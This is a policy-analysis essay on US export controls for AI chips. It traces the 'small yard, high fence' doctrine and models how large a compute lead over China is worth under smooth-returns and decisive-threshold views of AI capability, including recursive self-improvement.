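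In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Framework put the whole world under one licensing system. The United States and 18 allies faced no quota, China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out, and everyone else got a national allowance. The basic allowance was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. A cluster of 100,000 B200s, at roughly 36,000 TPP each, would have needed more than four times that, so a country outside the allied group could host one only if its operator met extra security conditions. The framework also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

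BIS's stated reasons changed less than its rules. It justified every round of controls by citing military uses or human rights abuses. But the first three rounds aimed to keep certain hardware from one country, while the fourth also aimed to decide where companies could build the most advanced AI. By then, maintaining a general US lead had become an explicit aim of the regulations.

### Where "small yard, high fence" came from

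The idea of strictly controlling a few things is much older than the slogan. In 1982, during an argument over Soviet access to American research, a panel of the National Academies of Sciences and Engineering proposed in *Scientific Communication and National Security* that university research be left unrestricted unless the technology met four criteria. It had to be developing fast, have direct military applications or involve production techniques, give the Soviet Union a significant advantage in the near term, and be available only from the United States or from friendly countries with equally secure controls. The panel thought part of microelectronics was the most visible of the few sensitive areas.

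Robert Gates, defense secretary under Presidents Bush and Obama, made a similar case for the whole export control system. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (2010), he called for "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items". As a CIA official in the 1980s, he had watched the government waste effort tracking technology that anyone could buy at Radio Shack, a chain of electronics shops. By 2010 the government was reviewing tens of thousands of export applications for European and NATO countries and approving more than 95% of them. The Arms Control Association's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* gives the common summary of the reform as "higher fences around fewer items".

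In his speech, Gates referred to walls and items but not to a yard. The present wording appears in Al Majalla's reprint of *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*, an October 2018 Foreign Affairs essay by the researchers Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, who credited the phrase to Gates. They argued against the first Trump administration's moves to separate the American and Chinese technology industries. American chip companies earned large profits in China and spent much of them on research, so broad restrictions would weaken the companies the government wanted to protect.

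In May 2019 Sacks recommended the approach to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. She said nobody could know in advance which technologies would be crucial to national security, and she proposed criteria instead of a list. In her view, controls made most sense for technologies that were essential to the military, that few experts outside the United States and like-minded countries understood, and in which the United States was truly ahead. She wanted officials and industry to review the results regularly.

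Sullivan adopted the phrase for a policy with a different purpose. Five days after the October 2022 rule, he said that the chokepoints for foundational technologies had to be inside the yard (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one country or a few companies dominate. He used the phrase again at Brookings the following April (Sullivan 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*), and it became the standard description of the administration's controls.

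Gates's original idea included moving items to lighter controls as they became less sensitive, but Estevez's fixed limit did not allow for that. As chips improve, more of them exceed the limit and fall under the controls, even if officials never change the rule. After BIS removed connection speed from its test in 2023, the limit covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

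### Do the two slogans fit together?

The United States can keep the yard small and still seek as large a lead as possible, because the size of the yard is the number of technologies under control, and the lead is how far ahead the country stays in each of them. A government could control a single product and try to be 20 years ahead in it. Sullivan's remark that a fifth of technologies would produce most of the success is consistent with this, since it supports controlling a few technologies and making a great effort on each.

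What he put on the list makes it hard to keep the yard small. Someone has to say which items are decisive and leave the others out, which is easiest in a threshold model. If a particular weapon depended on one kind of chip, officials could control that chip and leave the rest uncontrolled. Computing has no such clear boundary, because it is useful for nearly everything and many other things contribute to it, including memory, design software, factory tools, spare parts and engineers.

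Suppose that China can get more compute by importing chips, making them, or renting them abroad. A country that wants the largest possible lead over China has a reason to restrict each of these in turn. Once officials have cut off imports, further import restrictions gain them little, so chipmaking and renting become the obvious things to restrict next. US policy roughly followed this order, although the October 2022 rule restricted imports and chipmaking together. A fixed target, such as a lead of two generations, would let officials stop adding rules once they reached it, but without one they have a reason to continue as long as China has any source of compute left.

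Chhabra's tests partly solve this problem. They set the yard's boundary by what the United States can control, so officials don't need to know where a decisive threshold lies. A product stays outside the yard if China can easily make it or buy it elsewhere. But the yard then grows with the share of the supply chain that America and its allies dominate. In advanced chips that share is large, so the yard could include hundreds of products.

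In *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), a New York Times guest essay, Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS argues that the administration wanted to change the geopolitics of technology without upsetting the global economic order. He calls these goals "inherently in conflict" and thinks the administration was falling short on both. His criticism is about how much disruption officials would accept, so it would apply even if they had known exactly which chips were decisive.

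### Did the yard stay small?

Officials insisted that the controls were narrow. Estevez said BIS had targeted a subset of the chip industry and left China free to make older chips, at 28 nanometres and above, for products such as washing machines and car airbags. Sullivan said at Brookings in 2023 that the restrictions covered a narrow slice of technology and were not the "technology blockade" that Beijing alleged. Legal scholarship gives them some support. Steinfeld (2025) writes that American controls have historically covered as few technologies as possible, to avoid putting domestic producers at a disadvantage, and that the chip controls generally follow this principle.

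Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, argues that the "small yard" of restrictions became very large. By his count, BIS has added more than a thousand Chinese firms since 2022 to its Entity List, which names companies that can receive specified goods only under a licence. He complains that the administration never properly defined "advanced". It set the boundary for logic chips at 14 and 16 nanometres when leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5, and he says no one in the industry considered the older generations cutting-edge.

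This last complaint is convincing if the purpose is to protect the frontier. But a policy seeking the largest possible lead would set the boundary well behind the frontier, since a lower limit holds China further back. The definition seems arbitrary to Triolo because he is judging it by the small-yard slogan, while BIS was trying to maximize the lead.

Triolo overstates the doctrine's scope when he says it covered entire supply chains for wind turbines, electric vehicles and pharmaceuticals. Sullivan did name clean energy and biotechnology as force multipliers, but in a speech that was also about subsidies, research and immigration. His examples for export controls were logic and memory chips. None of the four rounds of chip rules restricted wind turbines.

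Whether the controls remained a "small yard" depends on what one counts. In January 2025 they still covered a limited set of products, as the officials had said. But critics are right that they had grown in other ways. They reached much further along the supply chain than in 2022, and a policy towards China had become a system of quotas for most of the world.

### Which model did the officials hold?

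Most of the public evidence suggests that policymakers assumed smooth returns to computing power, or at least believed that more is generally better. A force multiplier makes everything else somewhat stronger. Sullivan applied the term to clean energy as well as to AI, and hardly anyone expects a country to gain a sudden and permanent advantage by reaching a certain level of solar technology. The long list of military uses also suggests smooth returns, because many small steps add up to a nearly smooth rise, as with the supercomputers of the 1990s.

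Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, attributes the 2022 decision to scaling laws, which AI researchers had found a few years earlier. These laws describe how a language model's errors fall by a predictable amount each time developers multiply the compute and data used to train it. There is a hint of this idea in Sullivan's speech, where he credited recent discoveries to advances in hardware, algorithms and large datasets, but neither he nor Estevez mentioned scaling laws. The timing fits Miller's account fairly well. BIS issued the rule almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when officials who expected a lot from large models would have had to rely on research rather than public excitement.

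If Miller is right, officials thought that AI capability rises smoothly with compute. They could still have expected national power to jump once capability reached a certain level.

Triolo thinks US officials do believe in a threshold. He writes that the deeper argument for the controls is that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over the others. He quotes no official saying so in 2022, and he names only Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in connection with this argument. At the time, CSIS inferred only that the administration evidently believed AI would transform national security, because BIS intended to hold its limits constant while chips improved. Officials could believe that whether they expected smooth returns or a threshold.

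Both models can support the aim of the largest possible lead, so the aim alone doesn't show which model the policy rests on. Someone who thinks every doubling of compute helps will want more doublings, while someone who expects a decisive threshold but doesn't know where it lies may also want as many months of lead as possible, to be sure of having enough when the threshold is reached.

Officials may have sought as large a lead as possible because of how they treated costs. "We do not balance trade with national security," Estevez said, although he saw no point in stopping American sales of goods that were available everywhere. According to Triolo, nobody carried out a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 controls. In the smooth model, the American advantage keeps growing with the compute ratio, however little each doubling is worth, so an official who gives costs no weight will always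 prefer a larger lead.

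## What should controls aim for if capability rises smoothly with compute?

If AI capability rises smoothly with compute, the United States should widen its lead over China until the drawbacks of widening it further outweigh the benefits. It should seek the largest possible lead only if extending the lead has almost no drawbacks. Tests of AI models fit the assumption of a smooth rise fairly well. The value of a lead is harder to estimate, because the number of AI systems a country can run grows faster with compute than the quality of its best model does, and companies and public institutions may take years to put either to use.

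### The best compute ratio

In the smooth model the benefit of a compute ratio *R* is *b* × ln(*R*), where *b* sets how much a lead is worth. One doubling adds 0.69*b*, because ln(2) is 0.69. Suppose that holding the ratio costs *c* × *R*, which covers lost chip sales, enforcement and quarrels with allies. The net benefit is

*V* = *b* × ln(*R*) − *c* × *R*

Raising *R* by one small unit adds *b*/*R* to the benefit and *c* to the cost. The gain shrinks as the ratio grows while the cost of each unit stays the same, so the net benefit peaks where the two are equal:

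*b* / *R* = *c*, and therefore *R* = *b* / *c*

American companies would probably have more compute than Chinese ones even without controls, since they are building far more data centres. If *b*/*c* is below the compute ratio that would exist anyway, controls aren't worth having.

Take some invented figures: *b* is $100 billion a year and *c* is $10 billion a year. The best ratio is then 10.

| Compute ratio | Benefit ($ billion a year) | Cost ($ billion a year) | Net benefit ($ billion a year) |
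|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 20 | 49 |
| 5 | 161 | 50 | 111 |
| 10 | 230 | 100 | 130 |
| 20 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 40 | 369 | 400 | −31 |

Raising the ratio from 5 to 10 adds $69 billion of benefit, as does raising it from 10 to 20, but the first increase costs $50 billion and the second $100 billion. Any ratio between 7 and 14 comes within 5% of the best result, so officials don't need to know *b* and *c* precisely. Holding twice the best ratio loses $31 billion a year, while holding half of it loses $19 billion, so an official who might miss by a factor of two in either direction should lean towards the smaller lead.

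If *c* were $1 billion, the best ratio would be 100, and the ratio would grow without limit as *c* approached zero. Alan Estevez refused to balance trade against national security, which amounts to setting *c* at zero.

### If costs rise faster, or benefits do not tail off

A straight-line estimate probably understates the cost of very large leads. Lost sales can't exceed the size of the Chinese market. Once China buys no American chips, officials who want a larger lead have to curb smuggling, data centre rentals and sales of allies' chipmaking tools, and each is likely to be harder to stop than the last. Tight controls also push China to make its own chips, which raises the cost of holding a given ratio later.

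Suppose instead that the cost is $1 billion × *R*². A ratio of 10 still costs $100 billion, but raising it by one more now costs about $20 billion instead of $10 billion. The best ratio falls to about 7, where 100/*R* = 2*R*. It also depends less on how much a lead is worth. If that value doubled, the best ratio would rise from about 7 to 10, compared with 10 to 20 under the straight-line cost.

The best policy is very different if the benefit is convex, meaning that each extra unit of lead is worth more than the one before. Suppose a lead with ratio *R* brings a benefit of $0.5 billion × *R*² and costs $10 billion × *R*. At a ratio of 10, the lead brings $50 billion and costs $100 billion. At 20 it breaks even, and at 40 it brings $800 billion and costs $400 billion. The United States should therefore either get well past 20 or not seek a lead, and once past 20 it should keep going until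 costs start to climb more steeply. A smooth benefit justifies a moderate lead only if it also flattens out as the lead grows.

### How well capability fits a straight line

The best evidence on the shape of the curve comes from combining many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They built the scale without using the models' release dates or training compute, so the method did not impose a relationship between capability and either one. When they plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute, the points fell roughly along a straight line.

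Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Ho and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained with one recipe. Multiplying compute by ten added about 0.39 units of capability on average. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so ten times the compute was equivalent to about eight months of progress. In one of these families, Llama 2, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose clearly with size, apart from one small dip. The models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters scored 98, 106, 105 and 114.

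*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also treats the relationship as close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, though the slope of that line is less well established than its shape. The paper uses a slope of about 15 points on Epoch's index for ten times the compute, which is steeper than the roughly 9 points implied by Ho and colleagues' results. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, ten times the training compute would amount to between eight and 13 months of progress.

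Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) reached a similar result in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using one test of general knowledge and reasoning taken by 809 models. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by 2.2. A model that got half the questions right would rise to 69%, while one at 90% would rise only to 95%. They attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute, but only 32% of the variation across all models. Among models from the same developer, those near the top for efficiency used compute 41 times as well as those near the bottom. A compute ratio is therefore a much better predictor of the best model a country can build than of any one model.

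Because the index's units are arbitrary, a straight line on it does not necessarily mean that benefits follow a logarithm. Ho and colleagues found that capability also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. By their conversion, ten times the compute lets a model handle tasks about four times as long. If the value of AI rose in proportion to task length, a large ratio would be worth more than *b* × ln(*R*), although each extra unit of compute would still add less value than the last.

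The evidence is thinner for recent models. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of training compute have been uncertain since 2024, so the newer scores show a steady rise over time but don't establish a steady rise with compute. The pace may also be increasing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, five months after Claude Fable 5 set one of 162, which is about twice the usual pace. They treat this as a single data point and mention that AI's contribution to AI research could be speeding up progress.

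Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strongly AI progress speeds up AI research. For progress to keep accelerating without any growth in compute or staff, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think it has been rising. The smooth curve describes the past well, but whether it bends upwards in future depends partly on whether that figure reaches 15%.

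### The dispute over emergent abilities

For a time, many researchers believed that capability did not rise smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-digit arithmetic, which were absent in small language models, present in large ones, and hard to predict from the trend in small ones. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) recounts how this claim made it natural for policymakers to fear a rival "crossing the line" and to treat the compute needed to cross it as decisive.

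In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that the jumps came largely from how researchers had scored the tests. If a test gives credit only when all ten digits of an answer are right, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time scores 11%. At 90% per digit it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. The model's skill improves gradually, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became gradual improvements.

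Later results fit both the claim and the reply. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that most models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations do little better than guessing on a test of graduate-level science questions. Above that level, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. Anyone who had tested only the smaller models would have seen no progress and been surprised by the larger ones. Ho and colleagues built this pattern into their scale by assuming that scores on each test follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat while the test is too hard for the models, steep in the middle, and flat again once the test is too easy. Their single capability score predicted results well on tests that had plenty of them.

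The S-curves sit at different levels of capability, so their average rises almost in a straight line, as with the military uses of supercomputers. The smooth model is therefore a reasonable description of AI in general but a weaker guide to any one ability. People who use AI often need the whole answer to be right. A program with one faulty line may not run, for example, so the harsh scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised can be realistic. If a single dangerous skill went from useless to reliable within a year, a broad index would barely move.

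### Why running AI differs from training it

More training compute makes a model better, with diminishing returns. Once a company has trained a model, it can copy it at almost no cost, but every running copy occupies chips. A company with ten times its rival's compute therefore gets ten times the AI labour, even if the rival's best model is just as good.

Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents using the most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. They base this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Bogaart and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute installed since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. If 100 million agents were divided in the same way, 72 million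 would run in the United States and 10 million in China. These shares count chips by location, so China's excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The ratio of agents may also differ from the ratio of processing power. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its processing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Nvidia's H20 has fast memory, so it can add more to a country's AI labour than its rating under the export rules suggests.

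AI labour changes the best ratio, because part of the benefit now rises in a straight line. Let each unit of the ratio be worth *d* in extra labour, on top of the benefit from better models. Then

*V* = *b* × ln(*R*) + *d* × *R* − *c* × *R*, which peaks at *R* = *b* / (*c* − *d*)

If *b* is $100 billion and *c* is $10 billion, as before, a *d* of $5 billion raises the best ratio from 10 to 20. As *d* approaches *c*, the best ratio grows without limit. This argument for a very large lead doesn't depend on a decisive threshold, and it is better than any that officials offered in 2022.

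The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because export controls reduce the number of agents China can run without giving the United States any more. Suppose the United States runs 100 million agents. Raising the ratio of American to Chinese agents from 10 to 20 cuts China's from 10 million to 5 million, so the gap grows only from 90 million to 95 million. In a direct contest, such as one side's hackers against the other's defenders, the ratio may be what matters. But if the advantage comes from the difference in the two economies' output, the United States already has most of it at a ratio of 5, when the gap is 80 million agents.

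Better models could have the opposite effect, since they also make each agent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the number of AI researchers a company can run by a factor for their quality. Their figures imply that ten times the training compute is worth as much as running between 9 and 90 times as many copies. If a country had ten times its rival's compute for both training and running models, its effective AI labour would be at least 90 times its rival's, and the benefit would be convex. The range is very uncertain because it combines two older sets of estimates. China can also narrow the ratio in training compute by concentrating its chips.

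### Heim's argument about the whole ecosystem

In the 2025 RAND commentary, Lennart Heim bases his case for controls on the difference between training a model and running it. He compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent flagship product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost each and has no spare lines for trying anything new. Similarly, a chip shortage need not stop China from training one excellent model, but it limits how many Chinese companies can work at the frontier, how many experiments they can run, how widely they can deploy their models, and how much they can sell abroad. On this view, a strong Chinese model is not evidence that the controls have failed.

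Heim expected China to match American models during 2025, but it did not do so on Epoch AI's index. The best Chinese model of that year, DeepSeek-V3.2, came out in December with a score that OpenAI's o3 had passed more than seven months earlier. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed to about four months, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached a level that an American model had first passed in March. That gap is small given that the United States has around seven times China's compute, which supports Heim's main point even though his forecast was too early. In the text of his commentary, Heim gives the United States roughly ten times China's compute, but his chart shows 77% of the world's total for the United States and 12% for China, so the ratio is closer to six.

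Some critics doubt that ten times as many AI workers would do anything close to ten times as much work. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Ramez Naam is sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel bring dramatic gains. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to estimate the effect for AI research. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the effect of a small increase in any input is proportional to that input's share of the budget. If AI labour accounts for a tenth of research spending and keeps that share, ten times as much of it would raise total research effort by only 26%, because people and experiments would limit the gains. No laboratory publishes the true share, but it is probably rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

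Buyers seem to want more AI labour than they can get. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. While that lasts, a country short of chips loses AI work that somebody would have paid for. Each extra agent may still be worth less than the one before, so the labour benefit may also flatten out.

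Gupta and Reddie object to the premise that danger depends on how much compute a country has. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, on boards about a fourteenth as powerful as an Nvidia H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is designed to train software to identify radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers, and such software does not need a large data centre. For these uses, a higher compute ratio may have almost no benefit at any level the United States could achieve. This is a serious problem for controls that BIS has justified mainly by their effect on weapons. The objection weakens Heim's argument much less, because that argument is about economies, and a targeting system that runs on a drone does not help China staff its laboratories and offices with AI workers.

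Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the compute needed to train a model to a fixed and fairly low score fell 50-fold over about two years. Such efficiency gains don't change the ratio of AI workers between the two countries, because companies in both can use smaller models. But if AI became so cheap that each country could run more agents than it had work for, the ratio would stop mattering. The shortage of tokens suggests that this is still some way off.

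### How slow adoption changes the value of a lead

All of this assumes that a country can use its AI soon after getting it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but the drugs would still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They want to shorten such delays by reforming the institutions that cause them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put the delay between invention and wide use at decades in safety-critical fields.

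On this view, a lead of a few months from chip controls is worth much less. Suppose that American organisations start using a new kind of AI six months before Chinese ones, and that adoption spreads at a steady rate in both countries. If full adoption takes two years, the United States is 25 percentage points ahead while adoption spreads. If it takes ten years, the lead is only 5 points. If the lead is therefore worth a fifth as much, *b* is a fifth as large, and the best compute ratio in the first example above falls from 10 to 2.

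A country that adopts AI faster can also overtake one that started earlier. If the United States takes ten years to adopt AI and China, starting six months later, takes eight, China catches up two and a half years after the United States began and finishes first. On these assumptions, the American government would gain more from helping hospitals, factories and agencies use AI than from extending its lead by another month.

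AI research itself is the most likely exception, since AI companies can put a new model to work the day they finish it, so a short lead could compound. Kapoor and colleagues have started to test this possibility by asking AI agents to carry out open-ended research. Expert reviewers rejected the first papers the agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly. Much of the work of improving AI is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, so a lead might still compound, but the agents' weakness at open-ended research limits how far.

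Slow adoption affects a lead in model quality differently from a lead in the number of AI systems. A better model stops being an advantage once the follower has an equal one, and if organisations take ten years to absorb it, the follower will catch up long before the leader has made full use of it. A lead in the number of systems remains useful for as long as the United States holds it, and would matter more as adoption spread. But advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so chips sold to China in 2026 would add little to what its hospitals and factories could run in 2036. The balance in 2036 would depend much more on how many chips each country could make or buy at that time.

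## What should controls aim for if there is a decisive threshold?

If AI has a decisive threshold, a US lead matters mainly when AI reaches it. How many months of lead the United States needs depends on whether it needs time to prepare for a dangerous Chinese capability or to exploit its own. Chip controls can delay China by months, but they can't permanently keep it from reaching the threshold. The most likely threshold is the point at which AI can do AI research without human help, and researchers disagree about whether a short lead at that point would be decisive.

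### Absolute and race thresholds

With an absolute threshold, every country whose AI passes *K*\* gains a dangerous capability, such as a cyberweapon that could shut down a rival's power grid, even if other countries already have it. The United States would want to keep China below *K*\*, at least until it had secured its own grid. With a race threshold, only the first country to cross gains a lasting lead. The United States would want to cross first, by enough months to make the lead last.

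Let *t*₁ be the date on which the United States crosses *K*\* and *t*₂ the date on which China does. If American defences will be ready on date *D*, and the United States needs *m* months to make its lead permanent, the two aims are

absolute threshold: *t*₂ ≥ *D*

race threshold: *t*₂ − *t*₁ ≥ *m*

Controls delay *t*₂, so they help in both cases. Faster American progress brings *t*₁ forward, which helps in a race but helps in the other case only if American AI also speeds up work on the defences.

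A rival can cross an absolute threshold without training its own model. Abiri (2025) warns in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that future models could guide even modestly funded groups through making a biological weapon. If a company anywhere published the weights of such a model, controls on training chips would come too late, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Theft would have a similar effect, and Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state without help.

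### How many months controls can buy

The time-lag formula also gives the time China needs to reach *K*\* if China's shortfall replaces the compute ratio. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and China has a tenth of what *K*\* requires, it gets there in 12 months. Halving China's compute raises the shortfall from 10 to 20 and the wait to 15.6 months, a delay of 3.6 months. The delay would be the same if China started with a thousandth of what *K*\* requires. At the 50-fold annual growth that Epoch AI's best guesses imply, it would be only 2.1 months.

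Even a perfect embargo would only delay China in reaching the threshold. If China could never add another chip, better software would still raise its effective compute. At Epoch's best guess of tenfold a year, a tenfold shortfall would close in 12 months. Cunningham and colleagues give a slower rate. They find that the compute needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, China would need about two and a half years. This measure probably understates progress because it leaves out improvements made to models after their initial training.

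For the same reason, a level that takes a million chips today would take about 390,000 in a year and 150,000 in two years at the slower rate, or 100,000 and then 10,000 at the faster rate. To keep China below *K*\* permanently, the United States would have to shrink China's stock of chips at the same pace. At the faster rate, within three years it would be trying to stop clusters of a thousand chips. Controls against an absolute threshold are therefore worth having only if the United States has a use for the time they gain, such as securing its infrastructure or negotiating limits with China.

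In a race, the question is what compute ratio gives a lead of *m* months. Rearranging the time-lag formula gives these ratios, for three rates of growth in effective compute:

| Months needed to make the lead last | Ratio at 10-fold growth | Ratio at 25-fold growth | Ratio at 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 24 | 100 | 625 | 2,500 |

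Doubling the lead in months squares the ratio required, so controls can realistically secure a six-month lead but hardly a two-year one. If six months is enough and growth is tenfold a year, raising the ratio above 3.2 brings no further benefit, whereas in the smooth model it would still bring a little.

Nobody has a good estimate of *m*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI. It lists four things an American project to win the race would have to do: stay ahead, avoid war, keep control of its own AI, and turn better AI into a decisive advantage over other countries. It treats how to do the last of these as an open research question.

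### Why the largest cluster matters more than the national total

A country reaches *K*\* through a single AI project, so the date depends on how much compute it can bring together for that project. Barath Harithas makes this argument in his CSIS paper *Securing the AGI Laurel*. He projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (the chips that train and run AI) and China would have about 4.6 million. The Chinese figure left out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

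When Harithas wrote, the largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips, roughly 2% of China's projected stock. He thought China could match them and could probably keep up as American companies moved to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. By his estimates, a three-to-one American advantage in chips would therefore not stop China from equipping one leading laboratory.

Chip quality makes this harder than the counts suggest. About 1.9 million of China's chips were Nvidia's H20 and B20, versions made for the Chinese market, and the H20 is weak for training. Another 1.9 million were Huawei's. RAND estimates that 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips might match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200. On that estimate, one cluster would use about a sixth of the Huawei chips, or more because some of them were the weaker 910B. That would be expensive but possible for a government that made it a priority.

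The national gap looks wider now. Parrack put the American advantage at about nine to one in October 2026, although some of the difference from Harithas's figure arises because Harithas counted chips and Parrack measured compute. China's own production is still small. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an analysis in which Huawei supplies 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

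However, Parrack estimates that the ratio between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart is only about 3.5. If growth is 50-fold a year, a ratio of nine gives a lag of 6.7 months and a ratio of 3.5 gives a lag of 3.8 months. Epoch AI measured a gap of about four months, which is closer to the second figure, so the ratio between laboratories appears to be the better guide, at least if growth is that fast.

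China could narrow the gap further by pooling its compute, an objection that Parrack also considers. If China had a ninth of America's compute and gave all of it to one project, it would match any American laboratory that held a ninth of the American total. A laboratory with a quarter of the total would have 2.25 times as much compute as China's project, a lead of about four months at tenfold annual growth. This is an extreme case because it would leave no compute for the rest of China's economy, but a government convinced that a decisive threshold was near might still do it.

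Selling chips to scattered buyers delays China more than selling the same number to one laboratory, unless the buyers pool their computing power, which they may do. China launched a network in 2022 to pool computing power across the country, and Harithas reports that Chinese developers may already be training models across several data centres. He also expects China to hide its largest clusters, perhaps at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy electricity use attracts little attention. The United States might then learn of a major advance one or two years late. That delay is longer than the American lead, so officials could believe the United States was still ahead after it had already lost.

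Harithas expects concentration to stop working in the long run, because training a single leading model may take millions of chips by 2030. This is a good argument about a race to the frontier, where the leader keeps raising the number of chips a rival needs, but a poor one about an absolute threshold, because *K*\* stays fixed while software improves. China's patchwork of chips would therefore become more adequate every year.

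### Would full recursive self-improvement make a small lead decisive?

Most people who expect a race threshold think it will come from full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI models build their successors without human intervention. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, says the main dispute over American controls is whether full RSI would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. According to the note, Anthropic and many China hawks expect a decisive advantage, while Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and others regard RSI as another step in the normal development of AI.

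In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues show why it might not. In their model, better software leads to further improvements in two ways. Researchers can build on it directly, and it makes AI more capable, which helps with research. Suppose that software 1% better raises the amount of improvement achieved each year by *s*% directly. It also makes AI *v*% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises yearly improvement by *u*%. With the same chips and the same staff, progress keeps accelerating only if

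*s* + *u* × *v* > 1

If *s* is 0.7, *u* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.4, the total is 0.9 and progress slows down. If AI gradually becomes twice as useful in research, *u* rises to 1 and the total reaches 1.1, which takes the process across a threshold, and progress speeds up.

But the size of the effect depends on how far the total rises above 1, so crossing 1 does not by itself cause a jump. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in software takes 12 months. If the total is 1.1, the second takes 9.5 months. If it is 1.5, the second takes 3.8 months and the third about five weeks. The table shows how this affects a follower on the same path, six months behind.

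| Leader's software compared with the start | Leader's advantage if the total is 0.9 | If the total is 1.1 | If the total is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times better | 3.0-fold | 3.4-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100 times better | 2.3-fold | 4.5-fold | 20-fold |
| 1,000 times better | 2.0-fold | 6.5-fold | 140-fold |

A six-month lead could therefore become overwhelming or fade, depending mostly on a number that nobody has measured well. The calculation assumes that the follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing. Less compute would put the follower further behind, while stolen or published methods would help it catch up.

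A shortage of chips for experiments could also limit acceleration if better software can't make up for it. AI systems doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and a new method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far extra thinking can make up for a lack of chips. In the paper's baseline model, thinking substitutes well for chips, so software could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of them. But in a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, more thinking adds almost nothing unless compute grows too.

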